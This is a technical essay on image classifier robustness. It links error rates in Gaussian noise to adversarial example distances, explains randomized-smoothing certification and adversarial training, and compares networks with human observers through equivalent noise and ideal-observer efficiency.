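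A second method, entropy minimisation, goes further by adjusting the network to make its answers more certain. The entropy of an answer is −Σ qₖ ln qₖ, where qₖ is the probability the network gives to class k. It is zero if the network is certain and 2.3 if it rates all ten classes equally likely. TENT, the standard version, lowers the entropy by making small changes to the scale and offset of the normalised features after each batch. This works as long as the network's first choice is usually right, because the changes strengthen the features that favour that choice even when it is wrong.

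In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested five adaptation methods on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, one corruption at a time. A ResNet-50 averaged 77.1% accuracy over the 15 corruptions with TENT, and between 74.9% and 77.5% with the other four methods. These averages have the drawbacks described above, and there are no scores for the same networks without adaptation, so it is unclear how much adaptation contributed to the accuracy.

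The choice of method mattered more for a larger network. A ResNet-101 got 68.4% with TENT but 78.2% with SAR, a variant with safeguards against updates that make the network collapse. A small vision transformer got only 53.0% with either. Transformers normalise each picture separately and store no averages from training, so the first method has nothing to correct. That may partly explain the low score, but the transformer may also have been weak to begin with.

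How well a network adapts depends on which pictures it sees together. A hundred pictures with the same noise give a good estimate of the new means and SDs, but a single picture gives a poor one. When Nam and colleagues let the corruption change during the test, TENT on the ResNet-50 stayed at 77.2%, but two of the other methods lost about seven points each. An adapted network's score therefore depends on the particular stream of pictures, and shuffling the stream may change it.

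Adapted networks also become overconfident. Nam and colleagues tracked the calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, while TENT adapted to Gaussian noise, and found that it had tripled by the end. Even after a standard correction for overconfidence, it was 25 percentage points with TENT in Gaussian noise, compared with 9 for changes in brightness.

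## Random noise and worst-case changes

Every score in the previous section is an average over random draws of noise. An attacker who can inspect a network can instead search for a small change that makes it mistake a cat for a truck. The changed picture, called an adversarial example, often looks identical to the original. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, note that modern classifiers often have close to 0% accuracy when an attacker may move each picture by a distance of 0.5. That distance is about an eleventh of the length of the noise at severity 5 of CIFAR-10-C.

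Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, define both kinds of robustness in terms of the error set, which contains every point in the space of 3,072 pixel values that the network misclassifies. Corruption robustness is the probability that a randomly degraded picture falls outside this set, so it depends roughly on how much of the space around a picture the errors fill. Worst-case robustness is the share of clean pictures whose nearest error is more than a distance ε away. Ford and colleagues argue that the two are closely linked, and that adversarial examples should be expected given how often networks fail in noise.

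### From an error rate to a distance

Take a clean picture that the network gets right, and suppose that the decision boundary, the edge of the error set, is flat near it and lies at distance d. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the picture across. This part is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian draws whose squared weights add up to 1, so it is itself Gaussian with an SD of σ, however many pixels the picture has. The network fails whenever this part exceeds d. Its error rate on noisy copies of the picture is therefore

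μ = Φ(−d/σ), which gives d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian draw falls below t. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so with σ = 0.10 the boundary lies at a distance of 0.23. The noise itself has a typical length of 5.5, about 24 times as far.

| Error rate in noise of 0.10 | Distance to a flat boundary | Noise length ÷ distance | Average change per value, in steps of 1/255 |
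|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 43 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 24 | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 18 | 1.4 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 12 | 2.2 |

At a 1% error rate, an attacker who spreads the change evenly needs to alter each value by only about one of the 256 levels in an image file, which nobody would notice. Random noise has to be much longer to do the same harm because nearly all its length is in directions that make no difference, while the attacker's change is all in one direction. This difference comes from the large number of dimensions. With only three pixel values, noise of 0.10 would have a typical length of 0.17, less than the 0.23 needed to reach the boundary.

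The table also shows that the distance grows slowly as the error rate falls. To withstand every change of length 0.5, a network with a flat boundary would need an error rate below about 3 in 10 million in noise of 0.10. For changes of length 1.0, the error rate would need to be below 1 in 10²³. One should therefore expect small adversarial examples from any network that makes a measurable number of errors in noise, and Ford and colleagues conclude that explaining them does not require assuming anything strange about the network's decision boundary.

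The error rate μ in the formula is for one picture over many draws of noise, whereas a benchmark score averages over pictures. A network with 90% accuracy in noise of 0.10 might fail on a tenth of the noisy copies of every picture, which would put the boundary 0.13 away from each one. Or it might always fail on a tenth of the pictures and never on the rest, which would then have much larger margins. CIFAR-10-C contains only one noisy copy of each picture at each severity, so it can't be used to tell these cases apart. Ford and colleagues measured how the error rate varied across pictures for a network trained and tested with noise of 0.10, and found that it was at least 0.1% for about 40% of the test pictures. By the formula, the boundary lies within 0.31 of those pictures.

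### What changes when the boundary is curved

A curved boundary can make the formula wrong in either direction. Suppose the network classifies every picture within 5.7 of the clean one correctly and every picture beyond that incorrectly. Noise of 0.10 has a length of 5.54, give or take 0.07, so only about 1% of the noisy copies are misclassified. The error rate is the same as before, but the nearest error is 5.7 away instead of 0.23. A thin spike of errors could also reach almost to the clean picture yet take up so little space that random noise almost never lands in it. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved bounds on robustness to noise that depend on how strongly the boundary curves.

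One version of the formula holds for any shape of error set, but it guarantees a nearby error only for noisy copies of the picture, not for the clean picture. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from geometry, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. An attacker who starts from one of these copies therefore needs only a small change to cause an error. In the example with the spherical boundary, the typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the clean picture and the errors begin at 5.7, so the gap is about 0.16, which is below the bound of 0.23.

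Ford and colleagues tested whether the boundaries of real networks are flat enough for the formula to hold. For each of many test pictures, they found the noise SD at which the network failed on 1% of the noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly nudges the picture in the direction that raises the loss and shrinks the total change whenever it exceeds the size limit. The networks included an ordinary one, one trained with noise and one trained against attacks. Most pictures fell close to the line the formula predicts. The network trained against attacks departed from it most, with boundaries farther from the pictures than predicted.

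The formula fits single pictures much less closely. In one CIFAR-10 example with σ = 0.04, Ford and colleagues report that 0.21% of noisy copies were classified as "frog", that the formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.081, and that the attack found one at 0.159. An error rate of 0.21% would give 0.115, while 0.081 fits a rate of 2.1%, so one of the printed numbers is probably wrong. Either way, the attack's distance is 1.4 to 2 times the prediction. In an ImageNet example, the formula predicted 0.246 for one wrong class, but an attack that was free to choose any wrong class succeeded at 0.024, a tenth of that distance. The attack can also miss closer errors, so the distances it finds are upper limits on the distance to the nearest error.

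### Turning noise into a guarantee

Noise can also protect a network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier, make many noisy copies of a picture, classify each copy and let the majority decide. They proved that no change shorter than a certain radius can alter the majority's answer. If p₁ is the probability of the most common class among the noisy copies and p₂ that of the runner-up, the radius is

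R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

In practice, the runner-up's probability is set to its largest possible value, p₂ = 1 − p₁, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p₁). With σ = 0.25 and p₁ = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.32.

This is the earlier distance formula with μ = 1 − p₁, because the worst case in the proof is a flat boundary. An attacker who shifts the picture by δ also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Cohen and colleagues show that, of all classifiers that get 90% of the original cloud right, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its majority share falls to Φ(1.28 − |δ|/σ), which stays above one half as long as |δ| is below 1.28σ. A shift of 0.2, for example, can cut the share from 90% to 68% at worst. Any other boundary loses fewer votes, so curvature cannot break the guarantee. The guarantee covers only the majority vote,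 and the underlying classifier may still fail on a single picture after a tiny change.

Nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the most likely class and 100,000 more to calculate a lower limit on p₁, with at most a 0.1% chance that the resulting radius is wrong. If the limit is below one half, the method abstains. Each CIFAR-10 picture takes 15 seconds on a graphics processor, so the whole test set takes about 42 hours. Sampling also caps the radius, because even if the network assigns all 100,000 copies to the same class, the lower limit on p₁ is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 0.95 for σ = 0.25.

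They trained a separate 110-layer network for each noise level, adding noise of that SD to its training pictures. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test pictures that the vote classified correctly with a radius of at least the length shown, counting abstentions as errors.

| Noise SD in training and test | No attack | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% |
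| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% |

Stronger noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy on unattacked pictures. Even so, an accuracy of 47% is far above the chance level of 10% in noise whose variance is about 17 times that of the signal.

These accuracies are not comparable with those of a person who looks at one noisy picture, because the vote combines 100,000 independent noisy copies of the same clean picture. Averaging that many copies would reduce noise of 0.25 to less than 0.001. Accuracy on a single copy is probably lower, but the table sets a minimum for it, since a large radius requires a large share of correct copies. At σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.25 requires 84% of the copies to be right and a radius of 0.50 requires 98%. Adding up these minimum shares, including the columns for 1.25 and 1.50 that Cohen and colleagues also report, gives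 a single-copy accuracy of at least about 66%, 54% and 36% at the three noise levels. Ford and colleagues tested a different network on single copies and measured 90.4% at σ = 0.075, 77.5% at 0.15 and 62.2% at 0.25. At 0.25 the network still got 99.4% of its noisy training pictures right, so it handled noise much better in pictures it had trained on than in new ones.

### Removing the noise first

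The vote works with any classifier that does well on noisy copies, and one way to build such a classifier is to remove the noise first. Carlini and colleagues did this with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, which learns to restore pictures from any amount of Gaussian noise. They add the noise, scale the result to match the model's noise schedule, restore the picture and pass it to an ordinary classifier. The model uses pixel values from −1 to 1, which makes distances twice as long as on a 0-to-1 scale, so they halve the certified radius.

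An image generator normally removes noise in hundreds of small steps. Carlini and colleagues found that a single step gave higher accuracy. They suspect that the first step already uses all the available information about the picture, and that each later step adds fresh noise and makes the model fill in details that may belong to another class.

They certified 79.3% of the CIFAR-10 test set at a radius of 0.25 and 65.5% at 0.50, using a classifier first trained on a much larger image collection and then fine-tuned on restored pictures. Cohen and colleagues had reached 61% and 43%, and the best results in between were 74.9% and 63.4%. Accuracy without an attack rose to 91.2% with the same settings. The advantage disappeared at larger radii, where less of the picture survives for the denoiser to restore. At 1.00 they certified 35.5%, less than the 39.8% of an earlier method that trained its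 networks specifically for noise and used no extra pictures.

Later work has concentrated on the remaining weaknesses. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) uses the classifier's confidence to exclude from fine-tuning restored pictures that no longer show the original object, and claims the best certified accuracy among denoising methods at every radius. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports improvements of 2.7% and 3.8% at radii of 0.75 and 1.00 on CIFAR-10, and claims the best results there. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lets the noise level vary between pictures, so that the same system can do well at both small and large radii. The guarantees still cover only small changes and lower accuracy on ordinary pictures, as *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) points out.

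### Does training against attacks help in noise?

Adversarial training replaces random noise in the training pictures with deliberately harmful changes. For each picture, the program looks for the change δ of length at most ε that most increases the loss, then adjusts the network to reduce the loss on the altered picture. If the flat-boundary account is right, pushing the boundary away from the training pictures should also reduce errors on noisy pictures.

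In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) tested this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C. The table gives accuracies averaged over the five severities. The last row is for a network trained with noise of 0.10 in half its pictures.

| Training | Gaussian noise | Fog | Contrast | All 15 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures only | 47.1% | 88.5% | 76.4% | 74.6% |
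| Adversarial, ε = 0.05 | 76.0% | 80.8% | 65.9% | 81.9% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.10 | 83.4% | 77.5% | 63.5% | 83.4% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.20 | 85.1% | 71.5% | 59.3% | 82.9% |
| Adversarial, ε = 1.00 | 78.4% | 54.1% | 44.0% | 73.7% |
| Noise training | 90.8% | 78.7% | 66.3% | 85.0% |

A network trained on worst-case changes of length 0.10, and never on random noise, achieved most of the gain that noise training would have given. Noise at severity 5 has a length of 5.5, but its standard deviation is 0.10, so it moves a picture by only about 0.10 in any one direction. A training radius of 0.10 is therefore about the right size. If the decision boundary were flat and exactly 0.10 away, the error rate at severity 5 would be Φ(−1), or 16%.

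The radius has to stay small. Accuracy in Gaussian noise peaked at ε = 0.20 and fell at larger values, along with accuracy on clean pictures. Kireev and colleagues think several earlier studies found no benefit because they used networks that others had trained with large radii to withstand attacks. In their own tests, adversarial training that let each pixel value change by up to 8/255, a common choice, gave 73.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, slightly worse than no adversarial training. Ford and colleagues found that a larger network trained with the same limit improved from 76.3% to 80.9%, so the result also depends on the network and its training settings.

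Results on other image sets are less encouraging. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* reports that ordinary adversarial training often lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C, especially in fog and at low contrast. After tuning the radius, Kireev and colleagues raised accuracy by less than one point on a 100-class version of that benchmark. These results are averages over many corruptions, though, while the discussion above covers only Gaussian noise.

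The clearest exception for Gaussian noise comes from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Ford and colleagues tested a well-known network trained to withstand attacks on these digits and found that it got 78.2% right in noise of 0.30, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The attack-trained network appears to have learned to first turn every grey value black or white. This cancels small changes completely, but strong noise pushes many values past the threshold. The network's boundary is far from flat, and its robustness to attacks did not extend to strong noise.

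### Does training on noise stop attacks?

Ford and colleagues found that noise training moved the boundary away from the test pictures and moderately improved accuracy under attack, though less than adversarial training did. The distance formula suggests why this protection is limited. An attacker who may change each of the 3,072 values by 8/255 can move a picture a distance of up to 1.7. For a flat boundary to be that far away, the error rate in noise of 0.10 would have to be far lower than any realistic amount of noise training could achieve.

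Good accuracy at the noise level used in training also doesn't guarantee good accuracy at weaker levels. The noise vectors added to a training picture nearly all have the same length, so training controls the average loss only on a thin shell around the picture, not inside it. Kireev and colleagues trained a network with noise of 0.05 in every picture and found that its loss was lowest at just under 0.05 and rose when they reduced the noise further. Leaving half the training pictures clean largely fixed this on CIFAR-10. In a similar test on larger pictures, a network trained on half clean and half noisy pictures still had a loss about 1.6 times as high at σ = 0.20 as at σ = 0.45.

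### What accuracy in noise implies

A high error rate in noise is strong evidence of weakness to attacks. The isoperimetric inequality makes this certain for the noisy pictures, and the experiments on CIFAR-10 make it likely for the clean ones. Ford and colleagues used this to check published defences. Several had seemed to work only because they flattened the loss, so attacks that follow its slope could not find the errors that remained. None of these defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Testing in noise takes much less work than devising a stronger attack, and it would have shown early that these defences did not work.

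Accuracy on noisy pictures is weak evidence that a network resists worst-case changes. If a network classifies 1,000 noisy copies of a picture correctly, its true error rate on such copies could still be about 0.3%. With noise of 0.10, a flat boundary could then be as close as 0.27, and a thin region of errors could be closer still. Random sampling can support a guarantee only for the majority vote over noisy copies, not for the network's individual answers.

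A network's score on one kind of noise can fail to carry over to nearly identical noise. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network that had been trained on noise. At the highest severity, it classified 57% of the pictures correctly when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% when they used the published files of the same corruption, which were stored as JPEGs. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions. CIFAR-10-C avoids the effects of JPEG compression because it stores uncompressed pixel values, but two networks with equal scores on it may still respond very differently to a slight change in the noise.

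## Equivalent noise and efficiency as measures of an observer

An accuracy score in noise depends on both how hard the noisy pictures are and how good the observer is. A score of 60% could be poor, or close to the best any observer could achieve. Vision scientists therefore calculate the best possible performance and compare people with it. They also split a person's shortfall into two parts, one that acts like extra noise in the picture and one that comes from making poor use of the picture. *Why use noise?* (Pelli and Farell, 1999) sets out the standard method. *Anytime Prediction as a Model of Human Reaction Time* (Kumbhar, Sizikova and colleagues, 2020) uses it to compare people with a network on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures.

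### The ideal observer

The ideal observer is a calculation that makes the fewest possible errors, given the noisy picture and full knowledge of how the experimenter produced it. Tjan, Braje and colleagues (1995), in *Human Efficiency for Recognizing 3-D Objects in Luminance Noise*, worked it out for four solid shapes: a wedge, a cone, a cylinder and a pyramid. A computer drew each shape from eight viewpoints, which gave 32 clean pictures, or templates. On each trial the computer picked one at random and added Gaussian noise, and the observer had to name the shape.

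The ideal observer gives each shape i the score

L(i) = Σⱼ exp(−‖R − Tᵢⱼ‖² ÷ 2σ²) × P(Tᵢⱼ),

where R is the noisy picture, Tᵢⱼ is the template for view j of shape i, ‖R − Tᵢⱼ‖ is the distance between them over all the pixels, and P(Tᵢⱼ) is the chance that the experimenter shows that view, here 1 in 32. In practice, a program measures the distance from the noisy picture to each template, turns short distances into large weights, adds up the eight weights for each shape and names the shape with the largest total.

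With only two equally likely templates, the rule is to choose the nearer one, and the error rate is Φ(−d/2σ), where d is the distance between them. This is the flat-boundary formula from the previous section, with the boundary halfway between the two templates. Doubling the contrast of both templates doubles d, so the error rate stays the same if the noise also doubles. The same holds for 32 templates, because changing the contrast scales all the distances between them equally.

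### Measuring thresholds with and without noise

The experimenter first measures a person's threshold, the contrast at which the person reaches a fixed accuracy. Pelli and Farell used 64% for naming letters, and Tjan and colleagues used 79% for the four shapes. The experimenter then converts the threshold to contrast energy, E, by squaring the contrast at each point and summing over the picture. For a letter of uniform brightness, E is the area of the ink times the squared contrast. The strength of the noise, N, is the spectral density described earlier (variance times the visual area of one pixel).

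Measured thresholds in white noise, which has equal power at all the frequencies that matter, fall on a straight line:

E = k(N + N_eq).

Pelli and Farell knew of no exceptions. N_eq, the equivalent input noise, is the amount of noise that would have to be in the picture to explain the threshold if the observer added no noise of its own. The slope k is the ratio of signal energy to total noise that the observer needs. *Contrast discrimination in noise* (1987) relates N_eq to the level of internal noise and k to how efficiently the observer samples the available information.

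Two thresholds are enough to find the line. If E₀ is the threshold energy on a blank background and E is the threshold energy in noise N, then

k = (E − E₀)/N and N_eq = N × E₀/(E − E₀).

Suppose a person needs one unit of energy to read a letter on a blank background and five units when the added noise N is 8. Then k is 0.5 and N_eq is 2. The added noise must at least double the threshold energy, or measurement error can hide the difference between the two thresholds. If the noise is too strong, the person can't read the letter even at full contrast.

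The formula also shows why weak noise has so little effect. The variances of independent noises add, so the total SD is √(σ² + σ_eq²), where σ_eq is the equivalent noise as an SD. The contrast a person needs rises in proportion to this total. The figures below use σ_eq = 0.04.

| Added noise SD | Total SD | Rise in the contrast needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.045 | 12% |
| 0.04 | 0.057 | 41% |
| 0.08 | 0.089 | 124% |
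| 0.16 | 0.165 | 312% |

Kumbhar and colleagues estimated that their network had a σ_eq of roughly 0.6. For an observer with σ_eq = 0.6, the strongest noise in CIFAR-10-C would raise the total noise by only 1.4%.

In people, N_eq seems to correspond to real noise. Pelli and Farell report that for letters smaller than about one degree it matches photon noise, the randomness in the arrival of light at the eye. For larger letters it grows with the letter's area, and they trace it to the visual cortex. N_eq is about the same whether people detect letters or identify them. One researcher they cite got identical estimates from tasks with two gratings, 26 letters and 2,000 words. N_eq should have varied much more across these tasks if it merely reflected their difficulty.

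A σ_eq in pixel units applies only to the display used to measure it. If N_eq stays constant, doubling the width of each pixel quadruples its area and therefore halves σ_eq. If N_eq grows with the picture's area, as it does for large letters, σ_eq stays the same.

### What efficiency measures

Efficiency is the threshold energy of the ideal observer divided by that of the person, at the same noise level and the same accuracy:

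η = E_ideal/E.

The ideal observer has no internal noise, so its line passes through the origin and E_ideal = k_ideal × N. Dividing one line by the other gives

η = (k_ideal/k) × N/(N + N_eq).

The first factor measures how well the person uses the picture, and the second measures the loss from internal noise. An observer with k_ideal/k = 10% has a total efficiency of 5% when the added noise equals the equivalent noise, and 9% when the added noise is nine times as strong. In very strong noise the second factor approaches 1, so total efficiency approaches the first factor, which Pelli and Farell call high-noise efficiency. They contrast a high-noise efficiency of about 10% for letters with the 0.2% efficiency that other researchers found for gratings shown without added noise. Most of the loss in the grating result came from equivalent noise, and separating it out would have required a second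 threshold.

Tjan and colleagues call the same factor sampling efficiency, because an ideal observer that sees only a random m of the M pixels has an efficiency of m/M. The distances between the templates shrink on average by a factor of √(m/M), so the observer needs √(M/m) times the contrast, and hence M/m times the energy, to restore them. A person with an efficiency of 10% does as well as an ideal observer that sees a random tenth of the pixels, but the person may be using every pixel and giving some of them the wrong weight. Pelli and Farell chose a new name partly because the old ones were too restrictive.

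Researchers can also find the efficiency by keeping the picture the same and varying the noise. The ideal observer reaches the chosen accuracy at a noise variance of E/k_ideal, and the person reaches it at a lower variance, N. The person's total efficiency at N is N divided by E/k_ideal. The ratio of the SDs is the square root of the efficiency, so an observer with 10% efficiency tolerates a noise SD 3.2 times smaller than the ideal observer does.

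### How efficient people are

Tjan and colleagues tested two well-practised people, both co-authors, with the four shapes drawn in different ways. They showed each picture for one second and based the final estimates on 600 trials per condition. The table also includes letters, which Tjan and colleagues tested in a similar way. Pelli and Farell found an efficiency near 10% for letters.

| What people had to name | Human efficiency | Noise SD the ideal tolerates ÷ noise SD people tolerate |
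|---|---|---|
| Line drawings of the shapes | 2.7% | 6.1 |
| Shaded shapes | 3.3% | 5.5 |
| Large silhouettes | 4.5% | 4.7 |
| Small silhouettes | 7.8% | 3.6 |
| Letters | 10% to 16% | 3.2 to 2.5 |

Kumbhar and colleagues quote the range for the shapes as 3% to 6%. The original paper gives roughly 3% to 8%, and its "three to six" is how many times more contrast people needed than the ideal observer. For letters in common fonts, Kumbhar and colleagues cite work by Denis Pelli and others in which the ideal observer tolerated roughly three times the noise SD that people did, which agrees with the table.

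Internal noise can't explain these low figures. The strongest noise in the experiment was high enough to make internal noise negligible, and total efficiency at that level was nearly the same as sampling efficiency. People must have been using the pictures poorly. Relative to the ideal observer, they did worst on line drawings, which contained the most information of the four kinds. Shading lowers the contrast along the edges, so adding it made the task harder for the ideal observer.

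Part of the gap, though, arises because the ideal observer knew the exact pixel position of every shape, which people would hardly ever use. When Tjan and colleagues let the small silhouettes appear in any of 1,000 positions, the ideal observer needed twice the energy while people needed no more than before, so human efficiency doubled. Liu, Knill and Kersten, in *Object classification for human and ideal observers*, report efficiencies as high as 20% for a different task, matching noisy views of bent-wire objects that people had learned from 11 viewpoints.

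### Equivalent noise in a network without noise

An ordinary trained network has no internal noise, since it gives the same answer every time it receives the same pixel values, yet the formula still produces an N_eq for it. *Contrast discrimination in noise* allows for this because it defines equivalent noise by saying that the observer "behaves as if" its input contained a constant extra noise. Showing the same noisy picture twice can reveal real internal noise, because a person who has it, unlike the network, will sometimes change their answer.

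A positive estimate of equivalent noise, N_eq, may reflect a limitation other than noise. In *What Do Contrast Threshold Equivalent Noise Studies Actually Measure?*, Baldwin, Baker and Hess (2016) ask whether the method measures noise or nonlinearity, and stress that it works only if added noise affects the observer in the same way as internal noise. For example, a noiseless observer whose first stage treats every deviation from grey smaller than 0.04 as zero would miss a faint letter on a blank background every time, and the formula would give it a positive N_eq. Optics can have a similar effect in people. *Internal noise may not be so internal*, a conference abstract, points out that small uncorrected focusing errors weaken the signal before it reaches the brain, so the brain may be less noisy than the usual estimates suggest.

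A large N_eq is also not necessarily a weakness. The threshold on a blank background is E₀ = k × N_eq, so if two observers have the same E₀ and one has ten times the σ_eq, its N_eq is 100 times as large and its k is a hundredth of the other's. The smaller k makes it much better in strong noise. A noise-trained network that has learned to ignore small differences between pixels would keep a steady accuracy until the noise became strong, and under the formula this steadiness would count as high internal noise.

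Errors on clean pictures are harder still to fit into the formula. They can occur because a photograph is ambiguous or because the network relies on the wrong feature, such as a blue background for ships. Added noise doesn't imitate these errors, because it makes an observer fail on some copies of a picture and succeed on others, whereas a network that has learned the wrong feature fails on the same pictures every time. The formula also implies that an observer limited by noise will approach perfect accuracy as contrast rises, but more contrast doesn't help with an ambiguous photograph.

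One way to check is to lower the contrast without adding noise. This shrinks the signal but not the internal noise, so the internal noise should do more damage. The SATBench study described earlier included a version of this test with people, and cutting photographs to 20% contrast did not significantly lower their accuracy. Suppose σ_eq is 0.04, as Kumbhar and colleagues estimated for one person on CIFAR-10. The variance of this noise would be about 1/36 of the signal variance at full contrast and more than two thirds of it at 20% contrast. If internal noise caused most human errors on clean photographs, accuracy should have dropped. The comparison is rough because the SATBench pictures had finer pixels, which lets the eye average out more noise, but it suggests that most of those errors have other causes.

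### Photographs have no known ideal observer

Tjan and colleagues could calculate the ideal observer because they had all 32 possible pictures. They distinguish recognising a familiar object, such as one's own chair, from recognising a new member of a familiar category, such as someone else's chair, and they studied only the recognition of familiar objects. CIFAR-10 tests the recognition of new members, since the test pictures are new to the observer.

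Someone could still build the template observer for CIFAR-10 by giving it all the clean test pictures and their labels. Two randomly chosen photographs are about 19 apart, so the chance of confusing them at σ = 0.75, before clipping, would be Φ(−12.7), or practically zero. The observer would score close to 100% even in noise this strong, but only because it had been given the test pictures and labels. A fair ideal observer would need the probability of every possible photograph of a cat or a ship, which nobody can specify.

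Pelli and Farell suggest that in such cases, such as the reading of medical scans, researchers can report k itself, which still allows comparisons between observers on the same task. Kumbhar and colleagues instead use a network as the reference and report relative efficiency, the ratio of the noise variances at which a person and the network reach equal accuracy with equal signals.

Because a reference network is imperfect, relative efficiency is an upper limit on true efficiency, at least when the added noise is strong enough to make both observers' equivalent noise negligible. If a person has 25% of the network's efficiency and the network has 20% of the ideal observer's, the person's true efficiency is 5%. Relative efficiency can also exceed 100%. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), a review, describes an experiment with uniform noise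 in which people named 50% to 60% of objects correctly at a noise level where every tested network was essentially at chance (6.25% with 16 classes). People were therefore more than 100% efficient relative to those networks. Kumbhar and colleagues, by contrast, put human efficiency at only 0.6% of their own network's. Relative efficiency is hard to interpret without a description of the reference network and its training.

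### The limits of a single contrast

In a threshold experiment, the experimenter adjusts the contrast until accuracy is the same in every condition. Experiments with CIFAR-10 usually keep the contrast fixed, vary the noise and record accuracy. This takes less work, but it doesn't separate N_eq from k. If N is the noise level at which accuracy falls to, say, 60% at a fixed E, then N + N_eq = E/k, which is one equation with two unknowns. A low tolerance for noise could therefore come from high internal noise or from poor use of the picture.

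Researchers can try to estimate σ_eq from the point where the accuracy curve starts to bend down, as Kumbhar and colleagues did, but that point is hard to locate. Noise equal to σ_eq raises the total SD by 41%, and how much this lowers accuracy depends on the steepness of the curve, which differs between observers. An observer that finds many of the pictures easy may show no drop until the noise is well above σ_eq. Near chance or near the observer's best score, a wide range of noise levels gives almost the same accuracy.

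Measuring at two contrasts would solve much of this. Suppose an observer reaches 60% at σ = 0.10 with full contrast and at σ = 0.04 with half contrast. Halving the contrast cuts E to a quarter, so the total noise variance must also fall to a quarter:

0.04² + N_eq = (0.10² + N_eq)/4.

This gives N_eq = 0.0012 in units of pixel variance, or σ_eq of about 0.035. The calculation still assumes that the straight-line formula holds for photographs, which measurements at a third contrast could test.

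### Noise in one band of frequencies

Tests with white noise measure how much noise an observer tolerates, but not which spatial frequencies the observer relies on. Researchers test this by restricting the noise to a narrow band of frequencies. The method is called critical-band masking and was adapted from research on hearing. If noise in a band doesn't impair performance, the observer probably wasn't using that band. The width of a band is usually stated in octaves, each of which is a doubling of frequency.

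*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) applied this to people and networks. Fourteen people sorted grey ImageNet photographs, shown at 20% contrast with added noise, into 16 categories. The noise filled one of seven octave-wide bands, from coarse blotches at 1.75 cycles per picture to fine grain at 112, and the experiment measured how strong it had to be in each band before recognition failed. People were sensitive to noise in a band about one octave wide, as they are when recognising letters. The networks' bands were two to four times wider, so noise at high and low frequencies that hardly affected people still impaired the networks' recognition.

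Across networks, properties of the band explained 51% of the variance in shape bias, the tendency to classify by shape rather than texture. Among adversarially trained networks, they explained 66% of the variance in robustness. These are correlations. Adversarial training made networks more robust but widened their bands further, which is evidence against a simple causal link.

Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues (2026) followed this up with brain imaging in the preprint *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream*. They report that the human band is 1.5 octaves wide and the typical network's is about four. They define the human width as the range over which the noise power that halves accuracy is at most twice its minimum. The earlier figure of one octave may come from a different definition of width.

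Subramanian and colleagues scanned ten people as they looked at ten photographs, one from each of ten categories, with and without band-limited noise. They then used a simple program to try to identify the photograph from the pattern of brain activity. The program averaged the patterns for each clean photograph and chose the photograph whose average correlated best with the new pattern. They did this at five stages of visual processing, from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, to the ventral temporal cortex, which responds to objects and faces.

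The response to noise alone covered about two octaves in V1 and five in the ventral temporal cortex, but the band in which noise disrupted identification stayed at about two octaves throughout. The noise power needed to halve the program's accuracy rose eightfold (a factor of 2.8 in SD) from V1 to the ventral temporal cortex, where it approached the level that people tolerate when they name objects. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that V1 sets the width of the band and that later areas progressively suppress the noise.

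The experiment differs from ordinary recognition. The participants were watching for colour changes in a small dot, not naming objects, and the program only had to tell ten known photographs apart, without recognising objects in new ones. The match between the imaging results and human behaviour is still informative, because the 2023 data on people came from a real naming task.

### What the bands predict for white noise

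Most of the power of white noise is at high frequencies, because a picture has two dimensions and each octave therefore contains four times the noise power of the octave below it. This calculation assumes that the human and network bands have sharp edges and that both are centred at 19 cycles per picture, the centre Subramanian and colleagues report for people. The human band then runs from 11 to 32 cycles and the network's from 5 to 76. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the human band contains about 6% of the power of white noise and the network's about 36%. If the extra octaves gave the network no useful information, it would tolerate a noise SD only about 40% as large as people do.

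But the extra octaves also contain information. An ideal observer uses every available frequency and gives little weight to those where noise dominates, so a wide band can only help it. People's narrow band makes them less efficient than they could be. Whether a network does better than people in white noise therefore depends on how well it weights its frequencies. A network trained on clean pictures has not learned to give fine detail less weight, so it should do worse than people. The uniform-noise experiment in the 2023 review is consistent with this. That noise is also independent from pixel to pixel, and training on several other distortions did not help the networks cope with it. A network trained on white noise can learn better weights while keeping its wide band, so it could do better than people.

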